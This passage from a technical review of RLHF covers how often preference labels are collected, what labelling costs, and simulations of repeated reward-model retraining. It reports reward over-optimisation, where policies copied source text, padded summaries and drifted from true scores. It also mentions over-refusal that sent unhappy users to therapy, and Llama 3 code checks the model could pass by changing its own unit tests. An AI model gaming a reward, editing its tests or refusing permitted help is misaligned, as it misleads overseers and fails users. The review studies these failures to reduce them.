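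In the online version, labelling continued through all 2 million episodes of training, an episode being one output that the policy writes and the reward model scores. With N₀ labels at the start and N in total, the number due before episode n was

N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Training paused whenever the labellers fell behind. Three-quarters of the labels after the initial N₀ were due by the halfway point of training, so this schedule was also front-loaded. Ziegler and colleagues fitted the reward model once before training and 19 more times at equal steps in the number of labels, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far. If those refits split the later labels into 20 equal parts, the first came after about 51,000 episodes and the last after about 1.55 million. The policy would then have trained against a fixed reward model for the final 450,000 episodes, more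 than a fifth of the run.

In the offline version, people labelled only outputs of the original model, before training began. Scale AI's labellers then also compared the finished policies:

| Task | Labels per policy | Online policy preferred | Offline policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuation | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
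| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit comparison, which doesn't match its own results table.)

Labels collected in advance were enough for the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this is because these tasks need so little data. Another likely reason is that they kept these policies close to the original model (a KL divergence of 10 nats for cheerfulness and 6 for description), where the original labels still applied.

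The advantage on summaries is less certain than the table suggests, because it rests on one training run of each kind and runs varied considerably. The online policy also did better for news articles on an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries, but Ziegler and colleagues say that this gap may be largely noise and that the human comparisons are noisier still. In the human comparisons on Reddit posts, for example, the online policy with 60,000 labels lost 40–60 to the one with 30,000. Extra labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so a swing of ten points from an even split could easily be luck, and the online advantage is only 14 or 15 points.

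### Why continuous collection was hard to run

Ziegler and colleagues believed that their best summaries required online label collection, but they still planned to give it up. Their system gathered labels, refitted the reward model and trained the policy at the same time, and a bug in any of these broke the whole run. They couldn't easily work on one part at a time, and they often had to switch an online job to offline temporarily to debug it.

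Labelling during training did the most harm to quality control. Scale AI screened its freelancers by mixing in questions on which several trusted labellers had already agreed. These questions used the original model's outputs, so they looked like the real work at first but became distinguishable from it as the policy changed. Answers also had to come back quickly, so some of a poor labeller's answers might already have been used to train the reward model by the time anyone identified that person. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two of the researchers agreed about 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time.

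The summarising policies mostly copied. Those trained on 60,000 labels lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, and labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries by wide margins. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying, because this is a quick way to confirm accuracy. They partly blame the online set-up for their failure to notice. The frequent refits kept the proxy score close to the labellers' choices, but those choices differed from what the researchers wanted.

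In one training run, a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The instructions told labellers to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep, and the labellers had no way to stop the run.

For future work, they proposed training in separate rounds, or batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains. Each batch could take as long as it needed, leaving time to check the labels, and each part of the system could run on its own. They cited earlier simulations with a dialogue system in which batched and online training performed similarly.

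The team's own experiments could not show how much collecting labels in batches would help. The team had expected online collection to be crucial, so it set up a fast labelling pipeline and used it for the offline labels too. The offline policies therefore had stale labels without the better quality control that slower collection might have allowed.

### Four uneven batches

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They sent labellers large batches of comparisons and retrained on everything gathered so far. They call this "the offline setting", although "offline" elsewhere usually means labelling only once. The released dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

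Without the time pressure, the researchers trained each labeller, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest labellers. On a test set of pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. To check whether the labellers' standards were drifting, the researchers also repeated one standard comparison in most batches, between summaries from a supervised model and human-written ones, and found that the standards stayed about the same.

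Stiennon and colleagues improvised the schedule, choosing which policies to sample by "what seemed best at the time" rather than by a systematic plan. The figures below are totals from the sources they list for each reward model's training data. An optimised summary is one from a policy that had been through reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection against an earlier reward model.

| Reward model | Total labels | New labels | New labels with an optimised summary |
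|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0 |
| 2 | 41,914 | 31,124 | 4,192 (13%) |
| 3 | 47,145 | 5,231 | 4,793 (92%) |
| 4 | 64,709 | 17,564 | 15,074 (86%) |

Only 37% of all the labels involved an output that optimisation had shaped. The rest compared summaries from supervised models with human-written ones or with each other.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise a policy against a fixed reward model. They trained several policies against a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the third reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers' preference for them fell while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. This happened even though the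 researchers had already used two earlier batches of labels to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues later fitted the same rise and fall using a gold model in place of people.

The most strongly optimised policy reached a KL divergence of about 250 nats, while the policies in the main results stopped at 14 and 18 nats. Labellers preferred summaries from the smaller policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

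When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. This suggests that a policy trained hard against that model would gain by padding its summaries. ROUGE, a standard formula for word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labellers 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only 50% of the time, which is chance level, on summaries from the feedback-trained policy. The learned reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time on the feedback-trained policy's summaries.

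Careful labelling of summaries was slow and expensive. The training set took thousands of labeller hours, or nearly two minutes or more per comparison, compared with a few seconds for an Atari clip. Labellers had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. Training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days.

### What the early systems left unmeasured

The Pong agents and the over-optimised summaries show that a reward model stops tracking the true score when it is fitted once and then optimised hard. This doesn't mean every run needs a correction. The style policies of Ziegler and colleagues did just as well without one, though they stayed close to their starting policy.

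Nobody measured the best interval between corrections. Christiano and colleagues compared labels spread over the whole run with labels from its start, and Ziegler and colleagues compared 20 fittings of the reward model with one. Neither team tried two, five or ten fittings with the same number of labels. Stiennon and colleagues used four batches, but their results don't isolate the effect of the interval, because the later reward models also had cleaner data and better training settings, which could explain any improvement. Researchers moved to labelling in batches because it was easier to run and check, without knowing how much the longer interval worsened the results.

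A proper test with human labellers would have been very expensive. Testing five intervals, with three runs of each to average out noise and 60,000 labels per run, would have taken 900,000 labels, about 14 times as many as the whole summary dataset contains.

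## Weekly labelling rounds in chat-model training and their price

Three years after the summarisation project, Meta had 1.4 million comparisons for one family of chat models. That was more than enough to test five intervals between corrections, but Meta used the comparisons to improve the models, as Anthropic had done with a smaller collection the year before. Both companies worked in roughly weekly rounds. They probably chose a week as much because of the logistics of labelling as because of how quickly a reward model goes out of date.

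### Anthropic's five weeks of updates

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices. At each turn of a conversation, a worker saw two responses, picked the more helpful one and carried on from there. In separate sessions, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The labels came in three stages:

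| Source of the responses | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several samples (usually 16), chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

The last stage took about five weeks, at about 4,400 labels a week. In each round, the team had crowdworkers label responses from its best policies, added the new labels to the old ones, and trained new reward models and new policies from scratch. Bai and colleagues call this "iterated online RLHF", although it is closer to what Asghari and colleagues call periodic. The team used several policies at once because reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's responses, so labels from a single policy would have been less varied.

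They introduced the updates because their reward models became less reliable at high scores. In one test, they split the labels in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one while scoring it with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. This check needs no new labels, but it can't detect mistakes that both halves share.

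In another test, Bai and colleagues found that the reward model was less accurate when both responses in a pair scored highly. They explain that good responses are harder to tell apart, that the data contained few of them, and that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Fresh labels on a better policy's outputs supply more good examples, but they don't make the comparisons easier.

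Bai and colleagues set the coefficient of the KL penalty so low (β = 0.001) that the penalty had little effect, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with the weekly data to those trained without it. That comparison was not quite fair, since the updated policies had about 20% more labels and better training settings, so the team ran a second one. They fitted one reward model to the 44,000 helpfulness labels from the first stage, and another to an equal number drawn evenly from all three stages, about 15,000 from each. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy with the mixed labels. (The paper plots the ratings but doesn't state the margin.)

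This is good evidence that labels on a better model's outputs are worth more than further labels on the starting model's. It is weaker evidence for weekly correction, because only a third of the mixed labels came from the weekly policies, and another third came from best-of-n selection, which doesn't retrain the policy. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project. The mixed set required more labelling than its size suggests. Before collecting 15,000 labels on well-trained policies, the team had to train those policies, which took tens of thousands of earlier labels.

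Bai and colleagues collected no harmlessness labels in the weekly rounds, although policies had over-optimised for harmlessness earlier in the project. Many of those policies told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues blame the way they had asked for labels. Refusing to answer is easy to learn and hard to beat when the only aim is to avoid harm. Workers had always picked the more harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. More labels of the same kind would not have helped much. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask workers for the best response in future.

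### Meta's fourteen batches

Meta's labelling for its Llama 2 chat models, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes it, was far larger. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared responses from two versions of the model, and recorded how much better the preferred response was. The labels arrived in 14 weekly batches, of which these are five:

| Batch | Comparisons | Share of all comparisons collected so far | Average response length (tokens) |
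|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 0.4% | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 6% | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 20% | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 45% | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 100% | 259 |

The batches grew because Meta kept adding annotators, who also became quicker with practice. More than half of the comparisons came in the last four weeks. Christiano and colleagues had instead slowed their labelling as training went on.

Meta considered it important to collect new labels on responses from its latest chat models before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" as the chat model's responses change.

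Meta corrected the policy less often than it collected batches. Over the fourteen batches, it trained five successive versions with RLHF, or about one for every three batches if they were evenly spaced. Up to the fourth version, it fine-tuned the model to imitate its own best-of-n answers. After that, it added PPO.

A new round could also undo earlier progress. Meta trained the third version only on answers from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then included the best answers from all earlier versions and says this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

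Meta checked for over-optimisation by scoring its models with a second, more general reward model trained on public preference data. The two reward models' scores had not diverged, and Meta suggests that the repeated updates may have helped. It doesn't report a run without updates for comparison, so this is only a plausible guess.

Other results suggest that the in-house reward models scored the chat model somewhat too highly. By their scores, it overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. When people compared the largest model with ChatGPT on some 4,000 prompts, it won 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The tests used different prompts, and the human test covered only helpfulness, so the reward models don't explain all of the difference. But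 a developer who relied on the proxy score alone would have thought the model was further ahead than it was in the human comparison.

Labels also became less informative as the models improved. In later batches, annotators marked far more pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure". The final helpfulness reward model picked the annotators' choice 81% of the time when they had called one response significantly better, but only 55% of the time when the difference was negligible, where chance is 50%. Bai and colleagues saw a similar decline, with their final reward model right on 74% of held-out pairs from the starting model, 70% of those from best-of-n selection and 67% of those from the weekly policies. Meta's annotators also had to read responses 63% longer in the last batch than in the first. A late label therefore probably takes more work than an early one and improves the reward model less.

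### Six rounds for Llama 3, and less disclosure since

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used six rounds for Llama 3 and collected new preference labels in each. Meta fitted the reward model to all the labels collected so far, but trained the policy on only the latest batches. It trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from comparisons without using a reward model to score the policy's answers. This makes sense because a reward model can still learn from comparisons between older, weaker answers, but those answers are poor examples for a policy that has since improved.

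Meta also began to replace human annotators where it could. It says intensive human annotation could in theory fix the model's weaknesses in programming, but synthetic data is cheaper, available in larger amounts and not limited by annotators' expertise. Training the largest model on its own code didn't help, and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the generated code through syntax checks and unit tests, sent the errors back to the model to fix, and kept only the dialogues that passed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after the model revised them. The check was not fully independent, because the model also wrote the tests and could change them when its code failed.

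Meta considered it largely impractical to have annotators read very long documents, so it relied mostly on synthetic examples for that task. Human annotations made up only 2.4% of the multilingual fine-tuning data. These annotations were examples for the model to imitate, not preference labels, so the figure doesn't show how many preference labels remained.

Public information about later models is thinner. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their alignment data, quotes Llama 2's account of how Meta used its preference labels and finds nothing related in the follow-up work. That finding is slightly overstated, since the Llama 3 paper does give an outline. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He adds that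 the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. There is therefore no current counterpart to Meta's 14 batches, and treating weekly human rounds as today's standard practice means extrapolating from 2022–2024.

The shift away from human labels is clearer than its size. Developers now train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, as well as on learned preferences. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human labels and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. He says that, apart from preference labels, human data is now used mainly for writing prompts and providing material on the hardest tasks. This evidence does not show how often the largest developers still go back to people for judgements of style, tact or helpfulness, which no program can check.

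New human labels were still useful in 2025. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA researchers released a set of human preference labels and used reward models built from it to further train Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had already post-trained. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts where a language model, rather than a person, judges the answers, the new English reward model raised the score from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 80.7 for an earlier NVIDIA reward model. A reward model fitted to multilingual labels reached only 69.8, so new labels are not always better than old ones. Each policy trained against a single reward model, so the experiment concerns the quality of labels rather than the timing of corrections.

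### What one round costs

Chaudhari and colleagues describe repeated rounds of RLHF as expensive and time-consuming, but prices are hard to find. The most useful published figure comes from Lambert, who has experience of buying preference data. He says a smaller contract, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, costs roughly $500,000, and that larger contracts vary substantially. He doesn't say how many comparisons the $500,000 buys, so any price per comparison has to be an estimate.

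The lowest reasonable estimate counts only the labeller's time. Labellers in the 2020 summarisation project spent nearly two minutes or more on each comparison. Two minutes is also plausible for a chat model, since reading two responses of Llama 2's average length, about 350 words in total, takes around a minute and a half. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, two minutes of work costs 24 cents. No developer could buy labels at that price, because it leaves out recruitment, training, checking, software and the labelling firm's profit.

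A higher estimate starts from Lambert's contract. Spread evenly over six weeks, $500,000 comes to about $83,000 a week. If each weekly delivery held 10,000 comparisons, each comparison would cost $8.33. The 10,000 figure is an assumption, and the estimate depends heavily on it. At the 4,400 comparisons a week that Anthropic collected in 2022, the same weekly payment would come to about $19 per comparison.

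For expert labellers, such as programmers or mathematicians, both the hourly rate and the time per comparison have to be assumed. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes to check two solutions, each comparison costs $25.

| Basis of the estimate | Per comparison | One round of 10,000 | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only, two minutes at minimum wage | $0.24 | $2,400 | $9,700 |
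| $500,000 contract, assuming 10,000 comparisons a week | $8.33 | $83,000 | $333,000 |
| Experts, assuming 15 minutes at $100 an hour | $25 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |

None of these prices was disclosed by a developer. The first two rows differ by a factor of more than 30, mostly because so little is public. At those two prices, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would have cost between $340,000 and $11.8 million. The higher figure is probably closer, since running a labelling workforce costs more than the minimum wage alone, but a buyer of Meta's size may also have paid much less per label than a small one.

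Some of the labels that developers pay for don't end up in the reward model. Lambert expects developers to discard a larger share of the early batches, because buyer and vendor are still working out the instructions. If half of the first round and a quarter of the second were unusable, four rounds would leave 32,500 of 40,000 comparisons, and the effective price would rise from $8.33 to $10.26 per usable comparison. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model.

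Testing uses up more labels. Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from every batch to test its reward models, equal to 18% of its first batch and 0.4% of its last. In a round of 10,000 comparisons, the same test set would take a tenth, or about $8,300 at the contract price. A developer that runs small, frequent rounds therefore uses a larger share of its labels for testing, unless it accepts a noisier test.

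Disagreement between researchers and crowdworkers also adds to the cost. Anthropic's researchers chose crowdworkers mainly by spot-checking their writing, and agreed with them only about 63% of the time. Suppose the researchers were always right and the workers made mistakes independently. A majority vote of three workers would then match the researchers 69% of the time, and a vote of five would match them 73% of the time, a gain of ten percentage points for five times the money. Bai and colleagues instead relied on a large, varied set of single labels, hoping for a return comparable to that of a smaller, more carefully checked set.

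### Computing time and turnaround

Retraining adds computing costs to each round. *Llama 2* reports 200 to 400 iterations per PPO run and about 330 seconds per iteration for the 70-billion-parameter model, so one run took 18 to 37 hours. With 512 processors at $2 an hour each (both numbers are assumptions), a run would cost $19,000 to $38,000, and four runs $75,000 to $150,000. That is less than the contract estimate of the labels' cost but well above the minimum-wage estimate.

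Refitting the reward model from scratch also takes more computation with each round, because the labels accumulate. With four rounds of 10,000 comparisons each, the four fits process 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 comparisons. The total is 100,000, which is 2.5 times as many as one fit at the end. A developer who refitted a reward model after each of Meta's 14 batches, using all the labels Meta had collected so far, would process 6.6 million comparisons, 4.7 times as many as in one final fit.

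At the speeds Meta reports, a PPO run takes well under a week. Labelling is slower. Under the kind of contract Lambert describes, labels arrive once a week, and teams hope to see the data improving the model by the fourth or fifth delivery. A team new to the work may not manage this, but the contract continues, and the team has to keep collecting labels for models it has little confidence in.

Buying labels only when they are needed is harder still, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead and buyers have to book labellers in high-demand fields such as mathematics and programming weeks in advance. A developer who realises partway through a contract that later labels would be more useful can't always postpone them. If a developer waits for a check to fail before ordering a correction, the new labels could take weeks to arrive unless the labellers are already booked.

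## Four rounds of retraining in a controlled simulation

Anthropic and Meta asked people to rate their chat models only occasionally, so their records don't show how the true score changed within a round. A simulation that uses a gold model as the judge can show this. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four complete rounds of RLHF in such a simulation for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, to find out whether repeated correction removes over-optimisation or only postpones it.

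### One simulated round

The policy was a 410-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of small open language models. Wolf and colleagues first trained it to imitate good answers to instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating preference training. The first round started from this supervised model.

In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. A gold model with 7 billion parameters, the same one Coste and colleagues used in their single-round experiments, picked the better answer in each pair, in place of human labellers. Wolf and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels. It had 70 million parameters in the main experiments and 160 million in others. They then trained a policy against this reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.0001), and some policies reached a KL divergence of more than 200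 nats from the supervised model.

Every 300 steps, the researchers tested the policy on 2,000 instructions it had not trained on, and they later scored its answers with the gold model. That makes 20 tests a round and 160,000 gold scores over four rounds, compared with 4,000 labels for training. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. At the contract-based estimate of $8.33 per comparison, human training labels for eight runs would have cost about $267,000, excluding the cost of judging test answers.

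### Smaller gains from each round

The best results came from keeping all the labels and restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round. In the first round, the gold score rose and then fell, dropping below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even beyond that point. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, so the corrections reduced the problem rather than just postponing it.

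They didn't remove it, though. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

Theory also predicts that later rounds add less. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement-learning curve to the case where k equal rounds share a total distance d, and found that the final true score rises by b·d·log k. The second round therefore adds 0.69·b·d, the third 0.41·b·d and the fourth 0.29·b·d. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that each round starts where the last one ended. Restarting the policy every round breaks the second assumption, so the flattening that Wolf and colleagues saw is consistent with the prediction but doesn't really test it.

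The plateau after three rounds probably doesn't carry over to larger projects. A thousand labels is only half of what the proxies in the 2022 experiments needed to do much better than chance. Those experiments used different models and training settings, and the first-round reward models in this simulation were good enough to improve the policy for a while, but some of the early gain may come from having too few labels at the start. A developer who begins with tens of thousands of comparisons could reach the plateau sooner, or at a different level.

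Even a fifth or tenth round of retraining isn't guaranteed to end the need for correction. Wolf and colleagues describe their procedure as a case of performative prediction, where the standard guarantee that retraining converges requires small changes in the model to cause only small changes in its data. PPO doesn't generally meet this condition, because a slight change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy.

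### Which labels to keep

From the second round on, a developer has labels from several different policies and must decide which to use. Wolf and colleagues compared three options, always restarting the policy from the supervised model and using only the newest reward model:

| Labels used | Labels in round four | Result in round four |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 new | Much better than round one |
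| Equal sample from every round | 1,000, about 250 from each round | Slightly better than latest only |
| All labels so far | 4,000 | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

The ranking was already the same by the second round. The first row uses four seeds instead of eight because the team ran short of computing time. Sampling each instruction exactly once made little difference.

The latest-only runs are the clearest evidence in the experiment that fresh labels matter. Their reward models had 1,000 labels in both round one and round four, so more data can't explain the improvement. Unlike the round-one labels, the round-four labels covered answers from a policy that had already been optimised.

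But keeping all the labels meant having four times as many. Wolf and colleagues don't report a run with 4,000 labels on the supervised model's answers alone, so their results don't separate the benefit of having more labels from that of labelling later policies' answers. Anthropic's comparison of two equally large sets of human labels suggests that the source of the answers matters too.

Old labels may be especially useful if the policy restarts each round. It then begins by writing answers like those in the first set of labels and only later writes the kind that the newer labels cover, so the reward model has to be accurate throughout. Christiano and colleagues could more safely keep only the latest 3,000 labels because their Atari agents never restarted.

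### Whether to keep old reward models

A developer can also train one reward model per round and combine them, instead of pooling the labels. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores for each answer, taking the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and averaging the models' weights into a single model. The first two methods need every reward model to score every answer, so by round four they take four times as much reward-model computation as using only the newest model or the weight-averaged one.

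With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods did much better than using the newest reward model, and none matched pooling the labels. Ensembles had helped in Coste and colleagues' experiments, where all members trained on the same labels. Here each member was trained on answers from a different policy, so any given answer was probably far outside some members' training data.

Larger reward models, with 160 million parameters, improved both the average and worst-case scores a lot, and by round four the scores were close to those from pooled labels. Pooling is still the sensible default, because the labels are the main expense and refitting one reward model to 4,000 of them takes little compute.

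### What average scores hide

The average proxy score can match the average gold score even when the two models disagree about the best answers. This matters because training pulls the policy towards the answers that score highest. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

They first rescaled each set of scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best. The squared MMD is then

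MMD² = average of k(p, p′) + average of k(g, g′) − 2 × average of k(p, g)

where p and p′ are proxy scores of two different answers, and g and g′ are gold scores. The function k measures how close two scores are. It equals 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart; a common form is k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/2). If the two distributions are the same, a proxy score is on average as close to a gold score as to another proxy score, and the terms cancel.

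For example, suppose the gold model scores half of the answers +1 and the other half −1, while the proxy scores 90% of them −1/3 and the other 10% +3. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the MMD² between them is about 0.28. Optimisation would select exactly the answers that the proxy scores +3, although no gold score is higher than +1.

Within each round, the MMD fell at first as the policy moved towards the kind of answers that the labels covered, then rose as the policy moved further from the supervised model. It rose fastest in the first round, but also rose in the other three, including the later rounds where the average proxy and gold scores were close. So a correction makes the reward model reliable for a certain range of answers, but a policy that trains for long enough still leaves that range.

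MMD is also limited because it doesn't take into account which answer received which score. If the gold model scored half the answers +1 and half −1, and the proxy reversed every score, the proxy would be wrong about every answer but the MMD would be zero. This may explain why, in the paper's appendix, the MMD stayed low throughout the fourth round when only the latest labels were used, yet the gold scores were lower than with all the labels. A developer would also need to compare the scores answer by answer.

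### Where the policy restarts

Each new round also needs a starting policy. The choices were the supervised model, the policy from the end of the previous round, or a mixture of weights called linear interpolation towards initialisation:

start of round k = (1 − η) × (start of round k − 1) + η × (end of round k − 1)

Each new round starts from the latest policy when η = 1, and from halfway between the previous round's starting and finishing weights when η = 0.5.

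Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice. Continuing from the latest policy gave the worst results when Wolf and colleagues combined it with equal samples of labels from each round. Those policies over-optimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Policies restarted from the supervised model, with labels sampled the same way, improved in every round.

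Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that after long training a policy puts nearly all its probability on a few ways of answering. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trying different answers and reinforcing the better ones. If the policy hardly varies its answers, training has little to reinforce, even with a perfect reward model.

The labels probably became less informative as well. In these runs, the new comparisons came from the damaged policy, and comparing two nearly identical bad answers gives the reward model very little information about what a good answer looks like. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the damage to the policy itself. Doing so would require training a damaged policy against a reward model from one of the healthy runs.

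Interpolation did better than simply continuing, and its average gold score improved steadily from round to round, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover. The formula suggests why. Over several rounds, it gives the supervised model plus η times the sum of the weight changes from all earlier rounds. With η = 0.5, half of the first round's change to the weights remains at the start of round four, unless a later round reversed it.

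Restarting also has a drawback, because the policy begins each round from the supervised model and carries over what it has learned only through the reward model. With 6,000 steps per round, the fourth policy has had only 6,000 steps of training, although the project has run 24,000. Wolf and colleagues think interpolation could match or overtake restarting with more rounds, and it did benefit considerably from the larger reward model. They stopped at four rounds, so this is untested.

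### Correcting too late

These results suggest that when a correction is needed depends on what happens to the policy afterwards. If training continues from the latest policy, the correction has to come before serious over-optimisation. A late correction may improve the reward model without the policy being able to benefit from it.

If the policy restarts, a late correction mostly wastes computing time. The delay may even help the reward model, because answers from an over-optimised policy show where the scores were wrong. In the best configuration, every round did run for the full 6,000 steps before the next labels arrived. Restarting also comes closer to the assumption behind the square-root rule for the best interval, that each correction repairs the system completely. The cost of a correction then includes the lost training, which makes the best interval longer. On the earlier estimates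 for a model like Llama 2, restarting would add roughly a quarter to a half to the cost of a round, which lengthens the interval by only 11% to 21% under the square-root rule.

A developer could also save copies of the policy during training and go back to one from before the peak, which would keep some of the progress. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping when training doesn't restart from the supervised model, but they always carried forward the policy from the end of the round, so how far back a developer has to go is unknown.

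Wolf and colleagues did not test which interval between corrections works best, because every round had 1,000 labels and 6,000 steps. They could have split the same 4,000 labels and 24,000 steps into two long rounds or eight short ones. Shorter rounds might well have saved the policies that continued from the previous round, since those policies would have moved less far before the first correction. But shorter rounds might also have made results worse in the latest-only runs, where each new reward model would have had only 500 labels to train on.

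This test would be cheap, unlike the same test with people. One four-round run took about 35 hours on a single A100 processor, plus 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. Eight runs come to 424 hours, or about $850 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Testing three other intervals would cost around $2,500 if each also took 424 hours.

Even then, the answer would apply to a 410-million-parameter policy and a judge unaffected by fatigue or changing standards. Wolf and colleagues chose a small policy partly because policy size had made little difference to the curves of Gao and colleagues, but those curves came from a single round, so they don't show whether larger policies recover more easily. The gold model was also 100 times the size of the smaller reward models, and Wolf and colleagues describe no runs with deliberately wrong labels, as Coste and colleagues do. The ranking of the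 methods is more likely to hold for real chatbots than the number of rounds or the 200-nat threshold.

### Later experiments with repeated retraining

More frequent correction isn't always enough. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show this with a much simpler simulation in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. Their policy chooses points in a ten-dimensional space, and the true score is a formula with a single peak. After every 15 policy updates, the reward model receives the true scores of five new points and is trained again. This happens 4,000 times over a run.

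With a small reward model that kept only the last 50 points, the policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. Gauthier and colleagues explain that each time new data correct the scores in one overrated region, the policy has already moved to another.

Keeping every point in memory brought the policy close to the peak, but enlarging the memory to 500 points didn't reliably help. Increasing the reward model's two layers from 32 units each to 256 also largely solved the problem, even with the short memory. These results come from only five seeds each in a toy setting, but they are consistent with Wolf and colleagues on keeping old labels. They also suggest that a developer whose corrections don't seem to last should check the reward model's size and memory before paying for more frequent labels.

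Gauthier and colleagues also propose changing how the policy is trained. Ordinary RLHF treats the reward model as fixed during each round, although the policy's answers will soon be used to retrain it. Their method, foresighted policy optimisation, adds a term for the effect an answer would have on the next reward model. In practice, the term lowers the reward for answers that the reward model seems to overrate and raises it for those it seems to underrate. One version estimates these errors from the last retraining. If that retraining lowered an answer's score relative to a reference answer, the method treats the drop as a sign that the score is still too high.

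They tested this on a language model with 1 billion parameters, again with models as judges. Over 500 steps, the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt, the method chose one, and the policy was trained to imitate it. On 817 questions designed to catch common falsehoods, the version that estimates errors from retraining beat ordinary repeated RLHF 242 times, lost 201 and tied 374. This is weak evidence of a small benefit, because each version was trained only once.

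A second version did better, with 440 wins and 256 losses, but it needed judgements on all eight answers at each step, while ordinary RLHF needed one only on the chosen answer. With human judges, the second version would need 4,000 judgements instead of 500. Gauthier and colleagues didn't test whether ordinary RLHF would have done as well with the extra 3,500 judgements.

Some faults take more rounds to correct than others. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied an unwanted trait linked to better answers. They ran five rounds of retraining with pooled labels, a restart each time and GPT-4.1 as the judge. Retraining curbed the trait only in rounds four and five, when quality also improved more slowly.

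## One-off, periodic and continuous labelling compared

The retraining simulations each used a single interval between corrections, so they can't show whether shorter intervals work better. In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared schedules directly by training one chat model in four ways: with all the labels collected first, with periodic corrections, with continuous corrections, and with continuous corrections where the reward model's uncertainty determined which answers to compare. The fourth version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a policy trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance.

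### The four schedules

The policy was a Gemma model with nine billion parameters that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Asghari and colleagues built a simulated judge on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to supply the labels in place of people. The same judge determined the final measure, the win rate, which is how often it chose the trained policy's answer over the starting model's. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

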